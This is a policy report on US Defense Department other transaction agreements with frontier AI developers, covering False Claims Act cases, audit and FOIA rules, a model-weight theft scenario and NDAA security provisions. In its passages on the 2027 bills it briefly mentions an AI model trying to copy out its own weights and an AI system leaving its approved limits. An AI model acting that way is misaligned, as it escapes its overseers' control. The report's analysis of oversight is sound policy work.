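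The Justice Department has used the False Claims Act in cybersecurity cases since it began its Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the initiative produced seven settlements in 2025. Mintz's *Cybersecurity-Related Enforcement Under the False Claims Act in 2025* (2026) reports that most of that year's cases involved defense contractors.

MORSECORP, a contractor for the Army and the Air Force, agreed in March 2025 to pay $4.6 million to settle a False Claims Act case. The government alleged that the company's claims for payment over about five years were false because it had violated cybersecurity requirements, according to Alston & Bird's *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case with MORSECORP over Cybersecurity Program*. The whistleblower who brought the case received $851,000. In September, the Georgia Tech Research Corporation settled for $875,000 over cybersecurity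 requirements in its government contracts, the National Law Review reported.

The Justice Department's position is that it can bring a False Claims Act case against a company that promised to meet NIST SP 800-171, didn't, and billed the government anyway, even if there was no data breach. That makes the act a useful check on security terms that nobody inspects. But these cases ended in settlements, and Hogan Lovells notes that the government rarely takes over and litigates such suits, so courts have had few chances to test the theory.

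There appears to be no public cybersecurity false-claims case over an OT agreement, although one of the known cases might involve one, since public summaries often mention only "contracts". There is good reason to expect fewer of these cases over OT agreements, because the government builds them on security duties that the company accepted. If the agreement leaves out NIST SP 800-171, the company doesn't misrepresent compliance with it by submitting an invoice. Part 236 might supply a missing reporting duty, but that is unsettled.

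The government would also have to show that the security term was material, meaning that it mattered to the decision to pay. This is easier to show if the agreement makes payment conditional on security. If officials knew the company had not met the term and kept paying, the company has a strong defense.

Whistleblowers may matter even more for OT agreements than for standard contracts. An outsider can look up what DFARS 252.204-7012 requires, but usually only people inside the company or the government know what an OT agreement requires. Private suits are already the main source of these settlements, and a security engineer who has read the agreement could bring one.

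### The auditor-access rule

Congress requires one kind of inspection right in many prototype agreements. Under section 4022(c) of the U.S. Code, an agreement that "provides for payments in a total amount in excess of $5,000,000" must let the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, examine the records of every party and anyone else who takes part in the work, which could include a cloud provider. This right ends three years after the government's final payment.

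The rule is less strict for companies that the government hasn't audited before, based on their record in the year before the agreement date.

| Company's government agreements in that year | What GAO may examine |
|---|---|
| None that allowed a government audit | Nothing, because the rule doesn't cover that company |
| Only OT agreements or cooperative agreements, with some audit access | Only the types of records those agreements already opened |
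| A standard contract that allowed a government audit | The company's records generally |

A company could stay in the first row for years, because an OT agreement without an audit clause doesn't count as audit history when the company signs its next one.

The head of the contracting activity, who also has to approve a $200 million award, can waive the rule by finding that applying it wouldn't be in the public interest. The waiver takes effect only if that official notifies Congress and the Comptroller General, and explains why, before signing the agreement.

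### Does the rule cover a $200 million AI agreement?

The $200 million ceiling on OpenAI's agreement is 40 times the threshold, but the amount obligated is well below the threshold. Congress didn't define "provides for payments", so it is unclear which figure determines whether the agreement exceeds the threshold.

The company's best argument is that the ceiling only limits payments, which may never exceed $2 million. HigherGov lists the award's maximum potential value as $1,999,999. Elsewhere in section 4022, Congress set approval thresholds by what a project is "expected to cost", including all options, but it didn't use those words here.

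The argument for the ceiling seems better to me. The clause has to be in the agreement, so someone must apply the test at signing, before anyone knows the final total. If only obligated money counted, officials could sign a $200 million agreement without the clause, add funds in small steps and pass $5 million without an audit right. The section has no instruction for adding the clause later. A careful officer would include it from the start. OpenAI's separate agreement with Cyber Command, at a reported $3.5 million, would fall below the threshold either way.

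The exception for companies without an audit history applies to a party "or a subordinate element" of one, but doesn't specify whether a parent company's earlier contracts count. A new subsidiary might therefore qualify even if its parent had sold to the government for years. This could matter for OpenAI and xAI, because the department's agreement with OpenAI is with OpenAI Public Sector LLC, and xAI's appears to be with AIQ Phase LLC. GAO could respond that the parent also takes part in the work, which would make the parent's own audit history relevant. Neither company's audit history is public in enough detail to settle this.

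Even where the clause applies, it has limited use for security. "Records" could include a security plan or an incident log, but the word doesn't naturally cover testing a server. GAO decides whether to review the records, and it can report to Congress and make recommendations, but it can't withhold a payment or order a company to fix its network.

The Department of Defense's regulation on prototype agreements, 32 CFR part 3, has a section on access to records that stems from an audit policy the department adopted in 2003. The 2024 proposal to revise part 3 would keep access provisions for both the department and the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Those provisions don't replace a negotiated right to assess the company's cybersecurity.

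### What the inspector general found in 2021

The most direct evidence of how security terms work in practice comes from the inspector general's audit of consortia. From September 2019 to February 2021, the auditors examined 13 base agreements worth $24.6 billion and 57 of the projects under them. They visited sites, interviewed contracting staff and read the files, including the security requirements for people and facilities. They mostly chose the largest agreements in each service instead of sampling at random, so their results can't show how common the problems were.

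A study whose sample included five consortium managers found that officials relied on the managers to protect controlled technical information. In one Air Force project, companies needed an approved DD Form 2345, which certifies that a US contractor may receive restricted technical data, before they could see the attachments to a request for proposals. The Air Force left that check to the manager and didn't get a copy of the form until a company submitted its proposal. Only one of the five managers vetted companies for security before admitting them.

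Another document, a one-year plan of possible projects, was restricted to government agencies and their contractors. But the government signs its agreement with the consortium manager, so it wasn't clear whether the consortium's members counted as government contractors. An ordinary distribution label may not fit an OT agreement, just as the word "contract" in a copied DFARS clause may not.

The Army's agreement did contain the right security terms, but Army staff didn't follow them. The agreement restricted projects to US contractors, required members to have a current SAM registration, and required both the agreements officer and the security office to approve foreign nationals. Staff nevertheless awarded a project to a New Zealand company that had no current registration, without getting either approval. This is the clearest public example of a negotiated security term failing because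 the government didn't follow it, though the DoD Inspector General doesn't suggest that the company misused anything.

The auditors also worried about what members could learn by combining documents. One manager posted all its Navy solicitations on a public website, including the technology gaps and funding for each project. The Navy had decided that the information didn't need restricting, but the auditors thought the full set clearly showed what the government wanted in areas such as trusted microelectronics. Army staff working with an aviation and missile consortium had noticed the same risk and begun reviewing the combined list before releasing it. The same concern applies to AI developers that receive the department's test tasks, threat briefings and plans for future AI.

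The department agreed with 12 of the 13 recommendations. It only partly agreed with the one on a standard process for appointing agreements officers, because it wanted each component to keep some flexibility. It promised to address the vetting of members and the release of controlled information, and to promote security reviews of whole solicitation packages.

The Defense Department's main fix was to revise its other transactions (OT) guide in July 2023. In Federal News Network's *Growth of OTAs, corresponding myths gave DoD plenty of reason to update*, MaryKathryn Robinson, the department's director for contract policy, said the update responded partly to recommendations from the inspector general and GAO. The guide tells officers that handling rules must reach consortium managers and subcontractors, but Morrison Foerster's *DoD Issues Updated Other Transactions (OT) Guide* (2023) found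 "little substantive change" overall. As of March 2026, the federal oversight page for the *Audit of Other Transactions Awarded Through Consortiums* still listed four recommendations as open, including ones on approval levels and training for agreements officers.

### GAO's reports and the missing data

GAO's September 2025 review is more recent, but it mainly covers spending and production rather than cybersecurity. GAO analyzed federal records for fiscal years 2021 to 2024, compared them with the department's reports to Congress, and studied 18 weapon programs. Its findings are relevant here because the department has to identify work before it can check that work's security.

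The Defense Department reported 48 standard production contracts that grew out of prototype agreements in fiscal year 2023, but GAO found that only seven were standard contracts. Most of the rest were other transaction agreements, and officials said they had accidentally left a field out of the data request. Anyone who relied on the report would have assumed that many more projects had the standard DFARS security clauses than did.

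GAO also checked 2,431 consortium records from fiscal years 2023 and 2024. In 2,036 of them, or 84 percent, the department had correctly identified the member doing the work. The other 395 named the consortium manager instead. Agreements officers usually have the right names in their own files, so the department could find a particular company, but a search of the central database might miss it.

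Staffing is another weakness. Officials in one part of the department told GAO they had turned down some requests for production OT agreements because they lacked experienced agreements officers. Other officials doubted there would be enough officers to oversee major programs if demand grew and the workforce shrank. Negotiated terms take more effort to enforce than standard clauses because the officer has to know what each company promised.

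The department agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, to track standard production contracts systematically and to report consortium members accurately. GAO still listed both as open in January 2026. Congress had separately ordered the department to set up a process by December 2025 for tracking the number and value of awards to small businesses and nontraditional contractors, but the order does not cover the awards' security terms. GAO's next report on these agreements, *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (2026), covers only civil works research and prototypes.

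The inspector general found missing controls and one award that broke the rules, and GAO found bad records. Both described risks, but none of this is evidence that an adversary stole data through an OT agreement. The lack of a documented loss is only mildly reassuring, because a company with no duty to report a breach may not report one.

### What outsiders can see

Congress gave some OT records special protection from the Freedom of Information Act. Under section 4021(i) of the U.S. Code, nobody can use that law to force the department to release certain material for five years after receiving it. The protection covers:

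- proposals, their abstracts and supporting documents
- business plans that a company submits in confidence
- technical information that a company submits in confidence

The protection applies only if the company submitted the material in a process, competitive or not, that could lead to an award. Prototype agreements rely on the same authority, so the protection should cover them too. If the department received an AI developer's proposal in May 2025, it could withhold it under this provision until May 2030, almost three years after OpenAI's current agreement ends.

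The signed agreement isn't on the list, which helps explain how The Intercept could obtain redacted copies of the AI agreements through a lawsuit. A security plan is a harder case. If the company submitted it with its proposal and the parties later attached it to the agreement, the department could argue that the plan keeps its five-year protection. The public might then see a term that requires the company to follow its security plan without being able to see the plan itself.

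Congress has also required annual reports on prototype agreements. These must be unclassified and have no limits on distribution, though the department may add a classified annex. They must cover the projects' participants, payments, purpose and status, as well as successes and challenges. The reports don't have to include cybersecurity terms, so even a complete report might omit them.

The U.S. Code requires companies that use Defense Department money for research or development to state the dollar amount in any public document about the work. The rule exempts documents under 280 characters, and the secretary of defense can waive it case by case. A developer's blog post about a military prototype might therefore have to include how much the department paid, but not whether the company had agreed to report a breach.

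## Would the omitted clauses protect a frontier AI model?

The standard clauses protect government information and the systems that hold it. A frontier AI company's most valuable asset is usually its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and these usually fall into neither category. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own computers without the developer's safeguards or paying for its training.

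An agreements officer could therefore restore every omitted clause to an OT agreement and still do very little to protect the weights. Theft of the weights would matter to the department even if the thief took none of its data. A foreign military with a copy of the model could use it directly, or take its time searching for inputs that make the American version fail.

### A theft from the training cluster

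Suppose a company has a prototype agreement to adapt its model for military planning. The agreement contains every clause that a standard contract would have, with the wording adjusted to fit. The company trains its models on a commercial cluster (a large group of linked computers) that holds no CUI or other nonpublic government information. An intruder logs in with an employee's password and copies the weights of the model that the company sells to the public and the military.

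| Source of the duty | What triggers it | Does this theft trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| FAR 52.204-21 | Nonpublic contract information on the system | No, and the clause has no reporting rule anyway |
| DFARS 252.204-7012, security | Covered defense information on the system | No |
| DFARS 252.204-7012, reporting | Harm to a covered system, the protected information on it, or designated operationally critical support | No, unless the theft disrupts that support |
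| Assessment and CMMC clauses | Systems that hold the government's information | No, so assessors would have no reason to look at the cluster |
| Cloud clause | A cloud service that the company runs for the government | No, because the cluster only trains models |
| 32 CFR part 236 | Almost the same as 7012 | No |
| 32 CFR part 117 | A facility clearance, and possible espionage at any company location | Yes, if the company has a clearance |

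The company would face different duties if the weights counted as covered defense information. A commercial model's weights are unlikely to qualify, because the company developed the model for the general market, not in support of the agreement, and the department can hardly claim to restrict the release of something the company sells access to every day.

The only reporting duty likely to apply comes from the rules for cleared companies, which an OT agreement can't remove. An unexplained theft of frontier weights would surely count as possible espionage, so a cleared developer would have to tell the FBI. A developer without a clearance has no such duty, and even a cleared developer's report might not reach the agreements officer. Other laws may require the company to inform regulators or investors, but they don't give the department a right to know.

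In this case, even under an agreement with all the clauses, the company decides whether to tell the department and can rebuild the cluster before any government investigator sees it.

### The same theft with one fact changed

Now suppose the company had used the same cluster to tune the model on marked maintenance records, and the records are still there. That makes the cluster a covered system. Under 7012, the company should have met NIST SP 800-171 on it and must report the break-in within 72 hours, even if the intruder only wanted the weights. An OT agreement without 7012 should impose roughly the same duties through its CUI terms and the reporting term that part 236 requires.

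None of those duties arise if the company tunes the model on a separate, compliant system and the intruder copies the original weights from the commercial cluster. The clauses encourage companies to keep CUI off the main cluster, which is sensible, but this leaves the original weights on the less regulated system.

The question is hardest if the company deletes the records after training and moves the tuned weights back to the commercial cluster. The cluster then holds CUI only if the weights do. Models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, and the company made these weights specifically for the department, so there is a good argument that they need the same protection as the records. The company could answer that a file of numbers isn't a maintenance record and that nobody marked it as CUI. The parties can avoid the dispute by adding a sentence to the agreement that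 gives tuned weights the same protection as the data used to tune them.

Next, suppose the company never tuned the model on CUI, but the intruder takes a copy running in a government cloud at Impact Level 5. The department's cloud rules apply, including the limits on which staff may have access. Military users will have entered CUI, so the company or its cloud provider must also report the incident. At Level 6, the rules for classified systems would also apply.

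If identical weights are stored in the government cloud and on the commercial cluster, a competent thief will go for whichever copy is easier to reach. The cloud rules therefore can't keep an adversary from getting the model while a less protected copy exists elsewhere. They are still useful because they protect what military users type into the model and make it harder to tamper with the version those users rely on.

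### What a term aimed at weights would cover

The best-known framework for this kind of security is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the think tank RAND. It defines five security levels by the attackers a company could probably stop: amateurs at Level 1, criminal groups and insiders at Level 3, and top-priority operations by the most capable states at Level 5. RAND recommends keeping the weights on a few closely monitored systems, reducing the number of people who can access them, and hiring outside testers to attack the defenses.

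NIST SP 800-171 sets the same 110 requirements for a frontier model as for a list of aircraft parts. Its access controls and audit logs would help against almost any intruder, but NIST wrote the requirements as a baseline for CUI, not as a defense against a determined intelligence service. A term that required only NIST SP 800-171 on the training cluster would be only a start when measured against RAND's levels.

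| Part of the term | What the standard clauses cover | What a weights term would add |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Government information | The original weights, tuned versions and backups of each model supplied |
| Systems | Systems that hold that information | Every system that stores or runs the weights, including training clusters and outside clouds |
| Staff access | Screening of people who use CUI systems | A short list of people who can copy the weights, with checks on what they do |
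| Reporting | Network incidents that affect covered systems | Any theft or attempted theft, by any method |
| Testing | Compliance with NIST SP 800-171 | Outside testers who try to steal the weights, with results for the department |

The hardest part of a security clause to define is what it protects. A company's most valuable weights may belong to a model it hasn't released, and a clause limited to the models supplied to the department would miss them. A clause that covered everything would give the department a say over research it isn't paying for. One reasonable compromise is to require security measures only for the models the department uses, but require reports of theft for all of the company's frontier models. If anyone can download a model's weights, the clause only needs to protect them from tampering.

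Limiting staff access may not require a citizens-only rule like GE Aerospace's. Researchers can run experiments on a model without being able to download its weights, so a contract term can restrict who can copy them without affecting most jobs.

The reporting part needs its own definition of theft, because 7012 defines an incident in terms of computer networks, and that definition may not cover an employee who walks out with a storage drive.

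The department has the most to gain from an outside view in testing. In comments that the AI Now Institute republished, Heidy Khlaaf argued that independent assessment has always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems, partly because it checks that nobody has compromised any part of a system's pipeline. She thought the department had moved too fast on the four 2025 awards for such an assessment. Her broader claim, that commercial models are a much greater security threat than purpose-built military ones, is harder to judge because a purpose-built model has fewer outside users but probably also a smaller security team.

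### What Congress required for fiscal year 2026

Congress put two provisions on AI security into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, Public Law 119-60, enacted on December 18, 2025. Section 1512, which covers the department's own policy, gave the secretary of defense 180 days to develop a cybersecurity policy for AI systems and until August 31, 2026, to report on threats and countermeasures, according to a summary in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws.

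Section 1513 concerns companies and is the closest thing in current law to a requirement to protect model weights. It directs the secretary to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI that the department acquires, and then to make companies follow it (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The definition of the protected technology names model weights, along with source code, training data and details of the methods used.

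The framework must cover theft, tampering, poisoned data and incident reporting. It must prioritize the most capable AI systems, and its strictest tier must offer protection similar to that of national security systems. That is far more demanding than NIST SP 800-171 and closer to the top of RAND's scale.

Section 1513 has gaps, though. It covers only systems the department has "acquired", so it probably excludes an unreleased model, and a company could try to argue that it also excludes a hosted model on trial. The item on insider threats mentions only the department's workforce, although the list isn't exhaustive and the department could add the company's. A developer that supplies its model only through another contractor may also be exempt, because the section applies to companies that have their own agreement with the department.

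On its face, the provision reaches OT agreements, because it covers any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts the AI under "a contract or other agreement" with the department. Lawmakers also knew about the frontier AI awards when they wrote the act. Mondaq's *AI Implications in Senate and House Committees Versions of FY 2026 NDAA* recounts that the House Armed Services Committee adopted an amendment titled "Department of Defense Frontier-AI Contract Awards".

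It is unclear how the requirement would get into an OT agreement. Congress told the secretary to amend the DFARS "or take other similar action". If the department only amends the DFARS, the new rule will apply to standard contracts but not to OT agreements. Some commentators already describe the change this way. Lawfare wrote that the standards would become requirements for relevant procurement contracts, and Mondaq's *CMMC for AI* predicted that they would be imposed through the DFARS and CMMC.

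To cover companies with OT agreements, the department would have to take another step, such as instructing every agreements officer or changing 32 CFR part 3. The phrase "other similar action" is broad enough to allow this, and an order to "require covered entities" to comply arguably makes it mandatory. Section 1513 doesn't address existing agreements. The four 2025 awards would probably need modifications, which the companies could bargain over.

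Congress set a deadline of June 16, 2026, for a status update to the defense committees, but set none for the framework or the DFARS change. In July, *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) still treated the framework as something to watch for and suggested that Congress might have to be persistent in reviewing the update. The update didn't have to be public, so the lack of a public copy is little evidence of whether the department delivered it.

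Section 1513 requires the department to build the framework, as far as feasible, on existing programs, including CMMC, which is partly suspended.

Two other provisions could help. Lawfare reports that section 6601 requires the AI Security Center at the National Security Agency (NSA) to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. Guidance doesn't bind a company, but an OT agreement could adopt it by reference, and it would carry more weight with a reluctant company than a think tank's levels. Section 1533 requires a common method for assessing the department's AI models, including their security, by June 2027, and assessments of major systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues note that a system must have at least 500 users a year to count as major, and that systems used only for research or testing don't count. Many prototypes would therefore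 be exempt from assessment.

### What the 2027 bills would change

Congress had still not finished the fiscal year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act by mid-October 2026. The full House had passed a bill, but in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had approved one (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). The Senate had failed to take up its version, S. 4784, in a 50–46 procedural vote on July 14 (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026).

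The House bill's AI incident program is mostly irrelevant to the theft of model weights. In the May 2026 subcommittee text, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* defines an incident as an event in which an AI system causes unintended harm, leaves its approved limits, or performs badly enough to endanger a mission. Copying the weights meets none of these criteria. The program also covers any "vulnerability", which might include the flaw that let the thief in, so the department could learn about the flaw without learning about the theft. The same text reuses the section numbers 1512 and 1513 for different subjects, which will probably confuse people.

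The contents list in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) includes a section headed "Other transaction authority reporting". Better reporting would help fill the gaps in the department's records, but the heading doesn't suggest that the section would set minimum security terms.

One of the more direct proposals outside the main bills is the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June 2026. It would require a reporting clause in contracts and "other agreement" types for AI. It would apply to developers of frontier models, which the secretary would designate.

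| Event | Deadline after discovery |
|---|---|
| Theft of weights, unauthorized access to them, or credible evidence of an attempt | 72 hours |
| Foreign attempts to obtain sensitive information about a model, including through insiders | 72 hours |
| Supply chain compromise, or tampering with training data or safety filters | 72 hours |
| A serious vulnerability, or worrying model behavior that the company hadn't disclosed | 7 days |

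Under this clause, the company in the cluster example would have to report within three days. The bill covers any model that the contractor developed, so an unreleased one would count. It also covers a model that tries to copy out its own weights. The department would have 90 days to add the clause to existing agreements, though the bill doesn't specify what happens if a company with an OT agreement refuses the change.

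S. 4656 has very little on prevention. Under it, the department would learn of a theft, but the company would not have to do anything beforehand to make one less likely, so the bill would work best alongside section 1513's framework. The bill's text records no step after its referral to committee in June.

In October, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) described a Senate bill with new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. In the House, Representative Harrigan's proposed amendment to the annual bill called for strategies to protect the weights of advanced AI systems (House Rules Committee, 2026). Several lawmakers evidently see the problem, but most of these proposals would produce reports or plans, not a security standard that companies must meet.

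### Should minimum terms be mandatory?

Most people in this debate wrote about military AI or defense buying generally, so applying their arguments to OT agreements takes some inference.

*The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub 2026), a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, argues that the military's adoption of AI has moved faster than its oversight. It questions whether the department can get the data it needs to check proprietary systems, and objects that industry leaders increasingly shape the rules for acquiring and testing products they profit from. A negotiated OT agreement can create the same problem on a smaller scale if the company's lawyers write the first draft of its security duties.

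The government can refuse to sign an agreement with weak security terms, and an officer who knows the project may get better terms than a general rule would provide. The dispute with Anthropic showed how hard the department can push for terms it wants. But nobody has given agreements officers an order about model weights comparable to the one behind the "any lawful use" term.

There is also an economic case for minimum security requirements. If a foreign state steals a company's weights, the company loses some sales, but the rest of the country bears much of the damage. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore spend too little on security. Defenders of negotiation can fairly answer that frontier developers already guard their weights more carefully than maintenance records. That gives some reason to expect developers to try to prevent a theft, but little reason to expect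 them to disclose one.

The main argument on the other side is about speed. In his January 2026 strategy memo, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Hegseth declared that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Toh and Ayoub report that Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, similarly blames regulation and bureaucracy for the West's loss of deterrence against China. Congress partly agreed, requiring the department in section 1513 to weigh the security benefits against the harm of slowing AI development.

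This argument is strongest against requirements that take months to meet before work can start, and much weaker against a duty to report theft, which requires almost no work until something goes wrong. Fixed wording for that duty could even save time, since lawyers wouldn't have to negotiate it. And if the purpose of moving quickly is to stay ahead of China, a theft that gives China the model defeats that purpose.

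The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) warns that "punitive strings" discourage commercial companies from defense work. The warning is about proposed limits on share buybacks and dividends, so it only indirectly supports leaving security terms open. But the general point also holds for security requirements, because a ten-person startup can't build defenses against a foreign intelligence service, and a rule that required it to would keep it out of defense work.

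The security requirement is best tied to the model, not the type of company. Section 1513 already supports this approach by giving priority to the most capable systems. A developer that can train such a system has raised a great deal of money and can afford serious security. A small firm that adapts another developer's model may never hold the weights.

The cluster example supports the objection that the clauses don't suit AI. Copying the DFARS clauses into every AI agreement would create work for the company's compliance staff but leave the model's weights about as secure as before. Fixed rules also become outdated, which supports the preference of MITRE's Kwastel and Murphy for optional guidance.

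It is a good argument against those particular clauses, but it doesn't rule out a short mandatory term written for AI. That term could define the weights as a protected asset, require a report of any theft within 72 hours, and let outside testers check the defenses. The parties could then negotiate the technical measures, which change fastest and differ most between companies. Advocates of stronger rules seem open to this approach. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation counts section 1513 as a success in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, even though Congress told the department to keep the requirements "narrowly tailored".

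Making a term mandatory wouldn't guarantee that officials use it, as the absence of part 236 from the department's own guide suggests.
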